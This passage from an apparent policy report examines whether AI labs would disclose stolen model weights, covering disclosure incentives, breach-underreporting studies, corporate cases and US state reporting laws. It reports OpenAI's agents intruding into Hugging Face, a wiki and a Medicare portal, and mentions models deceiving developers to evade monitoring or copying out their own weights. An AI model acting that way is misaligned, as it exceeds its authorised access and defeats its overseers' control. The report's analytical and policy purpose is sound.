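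These incidents allow only a very rough estimate of how often a lab goes public with what it knows. Leaving aside distillation and the later list, OpenAI knew of an incident, or of its own role in one, before the public did in five cases: the forum breach, the Hugging Face intrusion, the wiki, the Medicare portal and the TanStack attack. It told the public itself in two of them, Hugging Face and TanStack. That is 40%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out incidents that OpenAI kept quiet and nobody exposed, which makes the company look more open than it is. Reporters may also pay less attention to small incidents that OpenAI disclosed promptly, which could bias the sample the other way.

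### Written promises to notify governments

The labs' safety policies offer little assurance that a government would hear of a theft, because most of their promises to notify governments concern a model's capabilities rather than incidents such as theft.

Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy said the company would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic level. That promise did not cover theft. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said the company would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. A stolen model might meet those conditions, but the company would decide whether it did, and it did not commit to sharing information even then.

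xAI, the developer of Grok, listed contacting law enforcement among the steps it would take if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event. That could cover a thief who was about to use a model in an attack. It fits a quiet theft by a state less well, because the lab might see no imminent event at all.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This could help other labs check for the same intruder after a theft, although outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share.

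The most concrete promise is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either category. A theft of weights would fit much better because it is a security breach in the ordinary sense.

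The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compares such promises in its AI Safety Index, which grades the leading AI companies. One indicator covers reporting serious incidents and notifying governments, so readers can more easily see which companies have promised anything. But an index based on public information can penalise a company for failing to disclose an incident only after the incident becomes public. Until September 2026, for example, it could not have counted the wiki incident against OpenAI. I would give more weight to a promise if it explicitly covered stolen weights, set a deadline and named the authority that would receive the report.

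### The main incidents compared

The distillation reports and the TanStack attack are not in the table, because too few of their dates are public.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the lab knew | Whom the lab told, and when | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum breach | Early 2023 | Not public | By April 2023 | Staff and board in April 2023, but not the FBI or the public | Probably not |
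| Anthropic's source-code release | 31 March 2026 | An outside researcher | The same day | The public, the same day | Probably not |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos | From 7 April 2026 | Not public | By 21 April | Bloomberg, for its report of 21 April | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Spring 2026, for about two months | Apparently the wiki's moderators, by June | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | The European Commission, date not public, and the public after 4 September | Possibly in the EU, but not in California |
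| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | By 10 September | Services Australia on 10 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From 9 or 11 July 2026, with signs inside OpenAI since May | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face and the public on 21 July | Not in California, according to state officials |

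## Judging whether a lab would tell anyone

The labs' record is too short for us to predict whether a lab would disclose a confirmed theft of its weights. But other companies have faced similar decisions many times, and most of their reasons for disclosing or keeping quiet also apply to labs.

### What a lab loses and gains by telling

Much of a frontier lab's value comes from having models that nobody else has, so investors would react badly to news that somebody had copied one. A lab might also have to announce the theft just as it was asking the public for money. OpenAI, for example, was reorganising in August 2026 ahead of a planned share listing, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Some of the damage happens whether or not the lab discloses the theft, because a rival with the weights can compete either way, so only the extra loss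 from disclosure matters to the decision.

Customers might ask whether an intruder who reached the weights had also reached their data. They would also have reason to worry because someone with the weights can search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards much more efficiently than someone who only sees its answers. Some of those prompts would probably work on the lab's live service.

The lab could also lose political standing. Labs ask governments for contracts, power supplies and light regulation, and a theft would give their critics a good argument for strict security rules.

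Lawsuits are a big part of the cost of ordinary breaches. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), companies that keep quiet about an attack probably do so because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically, though they usually argue that the attack was too minor to matter. Weights are not personal data, so a lab would face fewer claims from consumers, but shareholders and business partners could still sue.

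A public statement also alerts the intruder, who may delete evidence or switch to another way in. This is a good reason to wait a few weeks while the lab closes the holes, but not to wait a year.

Disclosure can also help a lab. An intelligence agency may recognise the intruder's methods or have a source who knows where the copy went, and a lab cannot buy that help. Telling other labs lets them look for the same intruder, but this mostly benefits competitors, so the lab gains only if they would do the same for it. A lab that discloses a theft early may also get some credit for candour.

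Disclosing a theft also lets the lab act against a rival. American Superconductor could not have sued Sinovel over stolen turbine software without revealing the theft, and a lab could hardly ask for sanctions against a company while hiding what the company did.

### When silence pays

A simple rule combines these considerations. Suppose that telling costs the lab L, after subtracting whatever it gains. If the lab stays silent, the theft comes out anyway with probability q, and the lab then pays L plus an extra penalty P for having hidden it. The expected cost of silence is q × (L + P), so silence pays when

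q < L / (L + P)

If L, the net loss from telling, is 100 and the penalty for hiding the theft is 50, the lab does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 67%. If the penalty is 300, that threshold falls to 25%. If the gains from telling exceed the losses, L is negative and the lab should tell whatever the chance of exposure.

If a state keeps the stolen model on its own computers, q may be low, and the likeliest source of exposure may be the lab's own staff. If n people know about the theft and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

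q = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the penalty is 300, a lab is better off disclosing the theft once 29 people know about it, compared with 110 people if the penalty is 50. A serious investigation at a large lab could easily involve 29 people, counting security staff, lawyers, executives and outside consultants. A lab that wants to keep a theft secret therefore has a reason to keep the investigation small, which also makes it less likely to find out what the thief took. These thresholds assume that each person decides independently whether to talk, which is doubtful, since colleagues may all stay quiet if they trust their managers and all talk if they don't.

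The rule also doesn't account for when a penalty arrives. An executive who plans to sell shares next year may not worry about a penalty three years away. If the lab's leaders count a later penalty at half its value, the threshold at P = 300 doubles from 25% to 50%.

Considering only the company's interests also leaves out conscience. Some executives would warn others even if it badly hurt the company, particularly at labs whose founders say they started them because AI is dangerous. Executives also have their own careers and legal risks to consider, so their interests may differ from the company's.

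Finally, the rule assumes that the lab knows what happened. The penalty for hiding a theft falls mainly on people who knew about it, so a lab that finds an ambiguous log entry may prefer not to investigate. It can then truthfully say that it never confirmed a theft.

### How often breaches go unreported

Nobody can count secret breaches directly. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, approached the problem through breaches that companies hid and outsiders later revealed. They collected 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on US stock markets between 2010 and 2015, and sorted them into three groups:

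- In 143 cases (52%), the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
- In 47 cases (17%), the company knew for at least two days and said nothing, and an outsider then revealed the attack.
- In 86 cases (31%), an outsider revealed the attack and the company called it immaterial, or did not respond.

If we exclude the immaterial attacks, companies withheld 47 of 190, about a quarter. Some of these companies may have intended to disclose the attack, since two days is a short time to understand a break-in, but in 30 of the 47 cases the company had known for more than two weeks.

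The researchers then compared share prices with the overall market. In the month after a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by an average of 0.72%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When an outsider revealed a withheld attack, they fell by 3.56%. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies tend to hide the worse attacks. Withheld attacks also scored higher on an independent severity index, though the difference is less clear, averaging 4.9 out of 10 compared with 4.3 for disclosed ones.

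The study's best-known figure, 40%, is an estimate of how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before managers choose to disclose it. It is easy to misread as the share of attacks that companies hide. In the study's model, investors mark down a silent company's shares a little in case it is hiding an attack, and a manager discloses when that markdown would be larger than the fall in share price from disclosure. If losses are spread evenly between zero and the worst loss that a manager would still disclose, the worst loss is twice the average, and the estimate is 2 × 0.72 / 3.56, or 40%. Without the assumption of an even spread, the data support only a minimum of 20%. Using the damage that companies later reported, instead of share prices, gives 69%.

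The share prices can also go into the simpler rule above. If L is 0.72% of a company's value and L + P is 3.56%, the company can expect to lose less by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below 20%. But these figures overstate P, the penalty for hiding an attack, because the withheld attacks were also worse and part of the 3.56% reflects the attack itself. Among the 38 companies that put a figure on their damage, those that had hidden an attack lost 2.3% more in the first days than the damage explained. A second test, which used differences between state disclosure laws to separate the effect of hiding from the severity of the attack, found no penalty, and if P is close to zero, a company can almost always expect to lose less by staying silent.

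Companies that waited two weeks or more and then disclosed the attack themselves did no worse than those that disclosed it promptly. There were only 20 of these delayed disclosures, but the result gives a lab little reason to disclose quickly.

The same paper contains a rough estimate of how many breaches become public. Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes yearly totals of breaches seen by dozens of security firms and other organisations, mostly without naming the victims. About 38% of these breaches in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average across industries, which implies that the average was about 5%. The totals include small breaches and private companies that may have had no duty to tell anyone, so they do not show that 95% of serious breaches stay secret.

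Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by company insiders while attacks remained hidden. Managers were more likely to trade this way where they could choose whether to report an attack than where state law clearly required it. Executives may therefore gain personally by delaying disclosure, even when the delay harms shareholders. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices drop when a company discloses its first hack, but only briefly. Disclosure may therefore hurt a company's share price less than executives fear, at least for ordinary hacks.

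Official surveys ask businesses whom they told about cyber incidents. In Statistics Canada's survey for 2017, only about one in ten affected businesses had reported an incident to the police. Many of the others had dealt with the problem themselves or considered it too minor. In the British government's yearly survey, most businesses that identify a breach don't report even their most disruptive one outside the organisation, and some of the rest tell only their IT contractor. These surveys have large samples and cover breaches that never made the news. But most of the breaches are trivial compared with a theft of weights, and a business that hides a breach from the police may also hide it from a survey.

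In 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom the gang was attacking. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. This is probably the best single estimate of how often victims report, because it does not depend on their honesty. But it covers only one gang, and many ransomware victims are thinking of paying the ransom, which gives them a reason to avoid the police that a lab would not have.

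In a 2023 poll of 400 IT and security professionals by the security company Bitdefender, 42% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and 30% said they had done so. The first figure was 58% in Bitdefender's 2025 poll, which covered 1,200 people in a different mix of countries. In a 2023 poll by Keeper Security, 48% of IT and security leaders said they knew of an attack that their organisation had not reported to outside authorities.

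These polls are good evidence that pressure to keep quiet is common, but they do not measure the share of breaches that companies hide. If each respondent had dealt with five breaches, and managers demanded silence in 16% of breaches, 58% of respondents would have been told to keep quiet at least once (1 − 0.84⁵). Respondents also decide for themselves which breaches should have been reported, and the companies that run the polls sell security products.

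The evidence suggests that victims often don't report serious breaches to the police and usually don't tell the public unless the law or an outsider forces them to. Almost none of this evidence concerns stolen trade secrets. Those thefts rarely trigger the laws that protect personal data, so victims probably keep them secret even more often.

### Google, RSA, Yahoo and Uber

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an intrusion from China, later named Aurora by security researchers, that had taken some of its intellectual property. Google disclosed it about four weeks later, on 12 January 2010, and said that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, which it was notifying. Adobe disclosed an attack the same day, and Rackspace and Juniper Networks acknowledged incidents soon afterwards. These four companies were less than a fifth of those targeted, and most of the others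 said nothing. Some may have stopped the attackers and had nothing to report, but others kept quiet about breaches. The public learned that Morgan Stanley was a victim only in 2011, after hackers published a security contractor's emails.

Aurora resembles a state's theft of model weights more closely than most breaches do, because the attackers were after source code as well as email accounts. Google had unusual reasons to disclose the attack. It was already unhappy about censoring its search results in China, and it said in the same announcement that it would stop. The US government publicly took Google's side.

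Even so, Google did not reveal everything. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the intruders had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Google users, which China could have used to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. A lab that discloses a theft may likewise leave out the part that matters most to the government.

The security company RSA made small devices that generate one-time login codes, and about 40 million were in use in 2011. On 17 March that year, RSA announced that hackers had stolen information about the devices that might help someone attack its customers. It refused to say publicly what they had taken because, it said, details would help attackers. In late May, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network. On 6 June, RSA confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen information, and it offered to replace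 many customers' devices. RSA's parent company set aside $66 million for the costs.

RSA told the public quickly but too vaguely. For 81 days, its customers had to decide whether to keep trusting their devices without knowing what the thieves had taken. RSA also had less to gain from silence than a lab would, because an attacked customer might well trace the attack back to RSA. A victim of a fraud planned with a stolen AI model will probably never find out which model the criminals used.

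Yahoo waited much longer to disclose a breach. Its security staff learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, and they told senior managers and lawyers. Yahoo didn't tell investors and users until September 2016, about 21 months later, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Verizon then cut its price by $350 million because of this breach and a larger one from 2013. In 2018, Yahoo's successor agreed to pay $35 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Yahoo had misled investors. This was the SEC's first case over an undisclosed breach.

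The price cut was ten times the SEC penalty. A lab worth $500 billion would lose $3.6 billion if its value fell by 0.72%. If the only extra penalty for hiding a theft were a $35 million fine, the lab would expect to lose less by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below 99%. Fines of this size can't change a lab's decision, so any deterrent has to come from investors, customers or the criminal law.

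After a data breach at Uber, the company's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, was convicted of a crime. According to the appeal court's account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), hackers found login keys in Uber's private code in October 2016 and used them to download personal data, including the driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the details of 57 million customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Sullivan had testified in that investigation.

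Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as security research. Sullivan kept this from Uber's general counsel and approved statements to the FTC that the breach had proved false. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but claimed nobody had downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

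A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026, which ended his appeals (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

The case has frightened security chiefs, but it is a narrower precedent than it may seem. Sullivan misled the FTC while it was already investigating Uber. The appeal court did not decide whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC, because Uber admitted that it had one and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused Uber to breach it. A lab executive who kept quiet about stolen weights, but made no false statement and was not dealing with an investigation, would be in a different position.

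Yahoo and Uber both kept breaches secret until control of the company was changing. A new owner or chief executive has less to lose by revealing a predecessor's secret than by keeping it. The same incentive may make exposure more likely at AI labs, where senior staff often leave and a share listing brings in outside lawyers and auditors. But we know about both cases only because the secrets came out, so they don't show how often such secrets stay hidden.

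### How labs differ from other companies

Journalists and investors closely watch the handful of frontier labs. In the 2018 study, companies that disclosed attacks had 14 financial analysts following them on average, compared with 10 for those that withheld them. Technology companies were also more likely to disclose. They made up 22% of the disclosing cases and 9% of the withholding ones, which means they hid about 12% of their serious known attacks, while other companies hid about 28%. Either of the researchers' suggested explanations could apply to labs: technology companies may be more afraid of lawsuits over silence, or they may be better at finding and fixing breaches.

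High valuations, by contrast, probably discourage labs from disclosing a theft. Labs pay many employees partly in shares, and an executive whose wealth depends on the share price has a personal reason to delay bad news. Amir and colleagues found that companies whose top executives held above-median amounts of stock withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. The study covered only 133 attacks, so that difference could be due to chance. It was clearer that the companies with more executive stock hid their more severe attacks.

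Labs also have closer ties to government than most companies do. The US defence department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, and OpenAI has appointed a former head of the National Security Agency to its board. A lab therefore knows whom to call, and may fear that officials will find out from their own sources. But the government could also cancel a lab's contract, which gives the lab a reason not to report a theft.

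Staff at AI labs talk to outsiders unusually often. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the hacked forum in 2023, and the breach came out because people who knew about it spoke to The New York Times. Employees also go public over much smaller matters than stolen weights. One researcher left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in a newspaper essay, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

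Employees who speak up can put their jobs at risk. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI accused him of leaking and said the memo was not the reason for his dismissal. California's frontier AI law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but an employee who goes to a newspaper generally has much weaker protection.

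#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

This question became more urgent in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR's outside investigation.

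OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but did not publish details. In its public statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

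The researchers reject this. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, which was part of the job, and gave this reason only verbally. Wang says the company objected to her having access to an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

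In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. They also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing more sensitive information or risking a lawsuit. The three researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, but they have given specific explanations that OpenAI could contradict.

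For stolen weights, how employees interpret the dismissals may matter more than why they happened. If staff conclude that even authorised contact with an outside auditor can get them fired, fewer will tell anyone about a hidden theft, which lowers q, each person's chance of talking. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 300, halving q from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of people who can know before hiding the theft stops being worthwhile, from 29 to 58. But the three published their letter within about a week of the first news reports, which suggests that dismissing people does not reliably keep them quiet.

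### Telling the government and telling the public

Most of the losses from disclosing a theft come from telling the public. A confidential call to the FBI does not move the share price, alarm customers or warn the intruder, and most of the help comes from the government. Suppose a lab loses 20 from a private report, through reduced control and awkward questions, and the government's help is worth 30. L is then −10, so the lab is better off telling the government even if nobody would ever have found out. It might still lose 100 by announcing the same theft publicly.

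Ordinary companies report to the police much less often than this reasoning implies, as the Hive case shows, and many expect little help if they do. A lab that has lost its best model to a foreign state can expect a lot of attention, and it may need the government's intelligence to find out who did it. But these reasons to report only apply if the lab recognises that a state is involved. OpenAI did not call the FBI in 2023 partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual, and a skilled state would want a lab to believe the same.

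A private report to the government can also make public silence more attractive. The lab can later say it hid nothing from the people who needed to know, which reduces its penalty, P, if the theft becomes public. If P falls from 300 to 50, the chance of exposure above which the lab is better off disclosing publicly rises from 25% to 67%. The government may also prefer silence, for example to watch the thief or protect a source.

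Prosecutors can instead make a theft public. After Google referred Linwei Ding's theft of AI secrets to law enforcement, the public learned of it when the Justice Department announced charges in March 2024, about two months after the FBI searched Ding's home. Such an announcement is likely if the thief is an employee whom police can arrest, but unlikely if a foreign intelligence service is responsible.

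These estimates apply to a US frontier lab that has confirmed a theft of its weights. They leave out any legal duty to report, and they are judgements based on thin evidence.

| Thief, as the lab sees it | Lab tells the government within three months | Lab itself tells the public within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who publishes the weights | 80–95% | 80–95% |
| Employee, acting alone or for a rival | 75–90% | 20–50% |
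| Criminals or a private hacker | 50–80% | 20–45% |
| Foreign state | 65–90% | 10–35% |

In the first row, the lab has little left to hide. Thefts by employees are the next most likely to be reported to the government, because the lab needs the police to arrest the employee and recover the files. For foreign states, the low estimate in the last column relies mainly on Operation Aurora, in which less than a fifth of the targeted companies disclosed the attack. The upper end allows for closer press attention and more talkative staff than most companies had in 2010. OpenAI was the first to disclose two of its five incidents, which would suggest a slightly higher figure, but neither involved the theft of anything as valuable as a frontier model.

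## Working out which reports the law now requires

The estimates of what a lab would tell the government and the public did not account for any legal duty to report. One way to see which duties exist is to apply each law to a hypothetical case in which hackers working for a foreign state copy the weights of an unreleased model from a US lab. The lab used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model and had revenue of over $500 million last year, so the strictest rules for frontier developers apply to it. The lab confirms the theft on 1 December 2026. The hackers took no customer records, nobody has been hurt, and the state seems to be running its copy only on its own computers.

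None of the US state laws written for frontier developers requires them to report a theft of model weights. Most of the other rules that might require a report apply only to certain labs, such as those whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

### Breach notification laws

The oldest laws that make companies report break-ins protect personal data. California passed the first, SB 1386, in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business had to tell Californians if an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information, meaning a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number with its access code. Other states followed, and all 50 have had such a law since 2018. Many have added other data, such as medical records, and some have set fixed deadlines. California has required notice within 30 days since January 2026.

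The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data more broadly and sets a shorter deadline. A company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

All these duties apply only to the loss of information about identifiable people. A file of model weights consists of trillions of numbers, none of which is a person's card number or medical record. A lab therefore has to report losing the card details and access codes of 1,000 customers, but not losing a model worth billions. US trade secret law lets the victim sue and the government prosecute, but it doesn't require the victim to report anything.

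The one serious argument for applying the GDPR to weights is that language models memorise parts of their training data, sometimes including personal details, and can repeat them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge case by case how likely it is that somebody could extract the data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that language models do not store personal data.

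If an authority found extractable personal data in the stolen model, the theft could count as a personal data breach, and the lab would have 72 hours to report it. But the authority's job would be to protect the people in the training data, and it would have no particular expertise in what a foreign state could do with the model.

### The state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. All three require reports of "critical safety incidents", and all three define these in nearly the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI legislation, has four categories:

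- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

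New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also require a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has been hurt in the example, so none of the three states requires the lab to report it as a theft of weights.

The laws differ more in their deadlines. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, it will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also sets a deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief, and the developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney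 general. A lab would find it harder in New York or Illinois than in California to delay the deadline by not confirming its suspicions.

Only California's law is in force in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and so do most provisions of the Illinois law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

New York's law also covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A lab that built the stolen model in California and had not yet released it could argue that New York's law does not apply to that model. If a thief took a checkpoint saved before training had passed 10²⁶ operations, those weights might not belong to a "frontier model" as the laws define it, even if the finished model would.

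#### If someone is hurt later

Suppose the state passes its copy to a criminal group, which uses the model in 2028 to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has now resulted in a death, so the lab has to report it once it discovers the connection. To discover it, the lab would have to find out which model the attackers used, and most tests for recognising a stolen model need access to its weights or its answers. Even if the lab reported the theft promptly after making the connection, the report would come more than a year after the theft, too late to help officials prepare.

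All three laws also contain an emergency rule. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But a theft only becomes a critical safety incident once someone has died or been injured, so the rule doesn't require a lab to report that a thief is about to use a stolen model in an attack if no one has been hurt yet. Legislators may not have intended this, and a sensible lab would call the police anyway.

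#### Whether another category could cover the theft

Catastrophic risk is the most plausible alternative category. The laws define it as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer must materially contribute to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. During the incident, a frontier model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

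A lawyer could argue that the theft itself causes a loss of more than $1 billion. The laws count intangible property, which could include weights, but exclude falls in the value of a company's shares. It is debatable whether an owner who still has the original has "lost" anything. The bigger problem is that the laws require the model to do something, and in a theft it is only what the hackers took. A stolen model is outside its developer's control, but "evading" that control suggests an act by the model.

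The answer might be different if the hackers had used AI agents. If a frontier model broke into the lab without meaningful human oversight and the loss was large enough, the theft might be reportable as a cyberattack by that model. The attacking model's developer might have to report it as well as the lab. But a state's hackers would probably supervise their agents closely, and the lab would have to know how the hackers had worked to tell whether the theft was reportable.

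The remaining categories do not fit the example. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no model deceived its developer. Oddly, a lab might well have to report a model that tricked its monitoring in order to copy out its own weights, even if nobody was hurt, but the lab does not have to report a foreign intelligence service copying the same files.

### How the condition of injury entered the laws

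California's legislators started with a much broader definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes a bill that covered any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights, whether or not it caused harm. Developers would have had 15 days to report to the attorney general. Under that version, the lab in the example would have had to report the theft by 16 December.

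By September the bill was narrower. In its analysis for a second hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made "to address opposition concerns". One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported it. The analysis does not link the new condition for stolen weights to any particular opponent.

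New York's legislature approved its own bill in June 2025, while California's was still under discussion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights, but only if the incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes that an AI model committed without meaningful human intervention.

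That condition is still much easier to meet than injury, because a risk exists as soon as a thief has a dangerous model. In the example, the lab would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours if its own tests had shown that the model could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If they had not, the lab could have argued that the theft was a commercial loss.

An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, had the same list and the same condition for stolen weights. The sponsors later removed independent audits and a section protecting employees who raise concerns, but did not change the rule on weights. That rule was narrowed afterwards, in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

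Hochul opened those negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor threatened to veto the bill unless it adopted the Californian text. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, then negotiated a compromise that kept several of the original provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

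New York thus kept its short deadline but adopted California's definition. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same combination.

| Text | Which thefts of weights count | Deadline | Maximum penalty, first violation | Would the lab in the example have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 draft | All | 15 days | Not yet set | Yes |
| California, as enacted | Those resulting in death or bodily injury | 15 days | $1 million | No |
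| New York, as passed in June 2025 | Those showing an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $10 million | Probably, if the model is dangerous |
| New York, as amended in March 2026 | Those resulting in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | $1 million | No |
| Illinois, as enacted | Those resulting in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | $1 million | No |

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. In all three states, these penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

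New York may be able to widen its rules without a new law. The amended act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would make AI safer or more transparent. The office might use this power to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody, but a lab could challenge that requirement in court because the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition.

### Safety frameworks and false statements

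Large frontier developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and how it responds to critical safety incidents. If a lab promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights, breaking that promise would violate the law. But the labs' known promises to notify governments are mostly about what a model can do, so a framework probably wouldn't require a report in the example.

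The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. After the theft, the lab could break this rule by assuring the public that its weights were safe, but not by saying nothing.

### What employees may report

An employee may be able to report the theft even though the lab does not have to. SB 53 protects certain employees who give the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager information about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Hiding a theft is not in itself a violation, so an employee in the example would have to base the report on the danger.

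That argument could succeed if the stolen model is capable of serious harm. The danger must come from the developer's activities, but the definition of catastrophic risk includes how the developer stores a model, and poor storage may have allowed the theft. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To decide who qualifies, the law uses a second, wider definition of those incidents, which includes thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property. This probably helps security staff qualify, since protecting valuable weights is part of their job. The wider definition does not change what employees may report, so it does not allow them to report a theft just because it costs the lab money.

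The Illinois law has similar protections, and employees there can also report to the state's emergency management agency. The engrossed bill likewise limits these protections to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's final law has no equivalent section. MultiState reports that Bores's office believed the state's general labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

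### The EU's Code of Practice

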